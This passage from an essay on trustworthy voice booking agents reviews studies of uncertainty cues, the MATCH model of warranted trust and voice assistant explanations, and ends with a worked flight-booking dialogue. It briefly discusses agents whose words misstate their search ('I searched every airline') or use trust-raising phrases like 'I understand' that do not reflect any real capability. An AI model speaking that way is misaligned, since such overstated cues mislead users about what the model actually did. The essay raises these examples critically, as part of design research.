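| Paying | A red "non-refundable" label | "You can't get a refund on this ticket. Shall I book it?" |

The order matters more in speech than on a screen. The traveller may have forgotten the refund rule by the time he pays if the agent mentions it before it starts searching, and checking the date after he pays is too late. De Visser and colleagues demonstrated their method with visual cues for unmanned vehicles, which is not evidence that spoken versions would work.

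*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) considers three kinds of information that an answer can include: where it came from, how confident the system is, and what its limits are. The hypothesis is that this information helps people assess the answer objectively. An agent booking a flight could give all three by saying, "The airline's website gives this price. I'm sure of it, but I haven't compared other sites." In the study, 160 people rated answers with such notes on a screen. The study did not measure whether people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, or whether the notes would work when spoken.

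*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. The level of detail at which the model's uncertainty appeared affected how much people relied on it and how they checked its answers. Fine detail is harder to convey in speech than on a screen, where an agent can highlight every doubtful phrase in a paragraph. A spoken agent can say "I'm sure of the price but not of the date", but few listeners could keep track of six such judgements.

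Ulmer and colleagues want models to also give the reason for their uncertainty. They warn that this is hard, because researchers still struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Mishearing is one of the easier cases. "I may have misheard the date, because 'thirteenth' and 'thirtieth' sound alike" is short, and the traveller knows at once what to correct.

### Cues that are hard to fake

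All these lines depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. A company can have its agent say "I searched every airline" as easily as "I searched four airlines". *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) addresses this problem with a conceptual model called MATCH. The model separates an AI model's real qualities (its ability, how it works and its makers' intentions) from the cues that users see or hear. It also includes the heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use to interpret those cues.

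Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. Researchers can test the last condition by changing that quality and seeing whether users' trust changes with it.

The agent's opening words, "I understand", fail the second condition because it had misheard the date. Such words may still raise trust. Belosevic and Buschmeier had 32 students rate whether a chatbot tutor could help with a maths problem (*Linguistic-Based Reflection on Trust Calibration in Conversations with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). Replies that went straight to the task averaged 1.93 out of 4. Those that began with a phrase such as "all right" and asked for clarification averaged 2.98, and those that used a word like "understand" and asked a follow-up question averaged 3.23. Asking questions can improve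 an answer, so the questions could explain most of the increase. The choice of words may account for the 0.25 difference between the last two averages, although it did not make the tutor more capable.

Belosevic and Buschmeier propose a second agent that helps students question words like "understand" in a chatbot's answers. In a spoken conversation, a second voice would take up more of the listener's time, so removing such words would be simpler.

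Liao and Sundar expect people to rely on heuristics when they lack the ability or motivation to examine information closely. Listeners may be especially likely to do so when they can't go back over what they heard. One heuristic is to take numbers as a sign of intelligence, so a spoken "87 percent" might impress people whatever it refers to. But the listeners in González and colleagues' experiment made better decisions when they heard a percentage. That system's confidence was reasonably well calibrated, so the percentage was informative.

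To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, which a company can make believable only by investing time, money or effort. Examples are thorough documentation, certification by an established review board, and a good record in audits. They borrow the idea from biology, where a signal is more reliable if animals that lack the quality it indicates don't have the resources to produce it.

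An agent that can only speak has difficulty showing that its claims are reliable, because "An independent auditor checked our search" sounds the same whether or not the audit took place. The agent's words need to be backed by something the user can check or claim later. For example, the agent might say, "If you find this flight cheaper today, we'll refund the difference." If the company honours that promise, missing a cheaper fare costs it money. The promise would protect the traveller from overpaying, but it wouldn't help him notice that the flight is on the wrong day.

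MATCH therefore does more to address honesty than to help users tell right outputs from wrong ones. A truthful overall success rate could meet all three conditions without helping a traveller spot a wrong booking. Liao and Sundar also acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford expensive cues.

The parts of the MATCH model have more evidence behind them than the model as a whole. Liao and Sundar draw on many studies of trust in websites, including a survey of 2,500 people who mentioned a site's visual design more than any other cue. They illustrate the whole model with a hypothetical app that suggests diagnoses, but don't test it on users.

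### Explaining how a voice assistant fails

Seymour and Such analysed responses from 1,290 voice assistant owners in the UK, each of whom read one of 24 descriptions of a fictional assistant. Every description explained how the assistant carried out a command. Some also covered privacy, such as where the company stored recordings, or security, such as a child using the assistant to buy things. Others included what the researchers called trust information, which was mostly about how the assistant could be unreliable, such as by mishearing a request, recording by accident, or not working without the internet.

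Seymour and Such conclude that reading about an assistant's unreliability made people more worried about its competence, while reading about privacy eased worries about privacy. On a seven-point scale, people who read about unreliability were 0.81 points more worried about competence than those who read about privacy.

Most of the significant results compare one kind of added information with another. Neither trust information nor privacy information alone produced a significant difference from the plain description. Only people who read about both unreliability and security risks differed significantly from that baseline, by 0.53 points on the competence question. The study therefore gives better evidence that the two kinds of information have different effects than that privacy information reassures people.

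More worry about competence may be an improvement, because a user who learns that assistants often mishear has good reason to trust them less. Seymour and Such cite an analysis of Alexa logs in which 26 percent of requests came quickly after another one, which usually means that the first had failed. The lower concern among people who read about privacy is harder to assess. Seymour and Such suggest that the facts may have been less alarming than people expected, which would be a good reason to worry less, or that people felt reassured because somebody had considered the risks, which would not.

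Participants then explained the assistant in their own words, and could reread the description. About a sixth of them had read that some third-party apps copy another app's name to steal information. Nobody mentioned this in the 400 explanations the researchers analysed. People may be even less likely to take in an unfamiliar warning that they hear only once.

The descriptions were on a screen and did not include any words spoken by the assistant, so the study can't show how people would respond to a spoken explanation. It also measured concern, not reliance. Seymour and Such advise designers to keep explanations short and specific, to give them while the user is doing the relevant task, and to offer a way to act on them. (They also recommend visual feedback and confirmation on a phone, which again needs a screen.)

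If an agent tells a traveller during setup that it sometimes mishears dates, he will probably have forgotten by the time he books a flight. When the agent reads the date back before searching, it reminds him of this weakness while he can still correct the date.

### The booking in fourteen seconds

The agent could use these ideas without reciting every caveat. Before searching, it might ask, "Helsinki, Saturday the thirteenth of March. Is that right?" The traveller corrects the date. If the cheapest fare it finds for the right day is 155 euros, plus 45 for the suitcase, it might say, "Tuesday the thirtieth, 6:40 in the morning, 200 euros with your suitcase. I searched four airlines, so others may be cheaper. Shall I book it?"

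This version deals with all three problems. The date comes first because the agent gives each cue when the user needs it, as in the method for visual displays. The price includes the suitcase because the agent no longer applies a hidden default, as Dubiel and colleagues intended with their third suggestion. The agent states the limit of its search without being asked. It also leaves out "I understand", which would be unsuitable under MATCH because it is unrelated to the agent's ability.

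At 150 words a minute, the agent's two lines take about 14 seconds to say, compared with 9 for the original answer. Fourteen seconds is close to the length of the spoken explanations that worked best for González and colleagues, but they tested factual questions rather than bookings. No experiment described here has tested this wording.

A booking agent should check every date with the user, even though checking only the doubtful ones is more efficient. Each check takes about four seconds. Suppose the agent mishears 5 dates in every 100. Checking all 100 takes 400 seconds and gives users a chance to catch five errors, which is 80 seconds per error. If the agent checks only the 10 dates it is least sure of, and these include four of the errors, it spends 10 seconds per error. But one person in a hundred then buys a ticket for the wrong day, and avoiding that is worth a few extra seconds per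 booking. An agent that gives weather forecasts could check only the dates it is unsure of, because a user who hears the wrong forecast can ask again.
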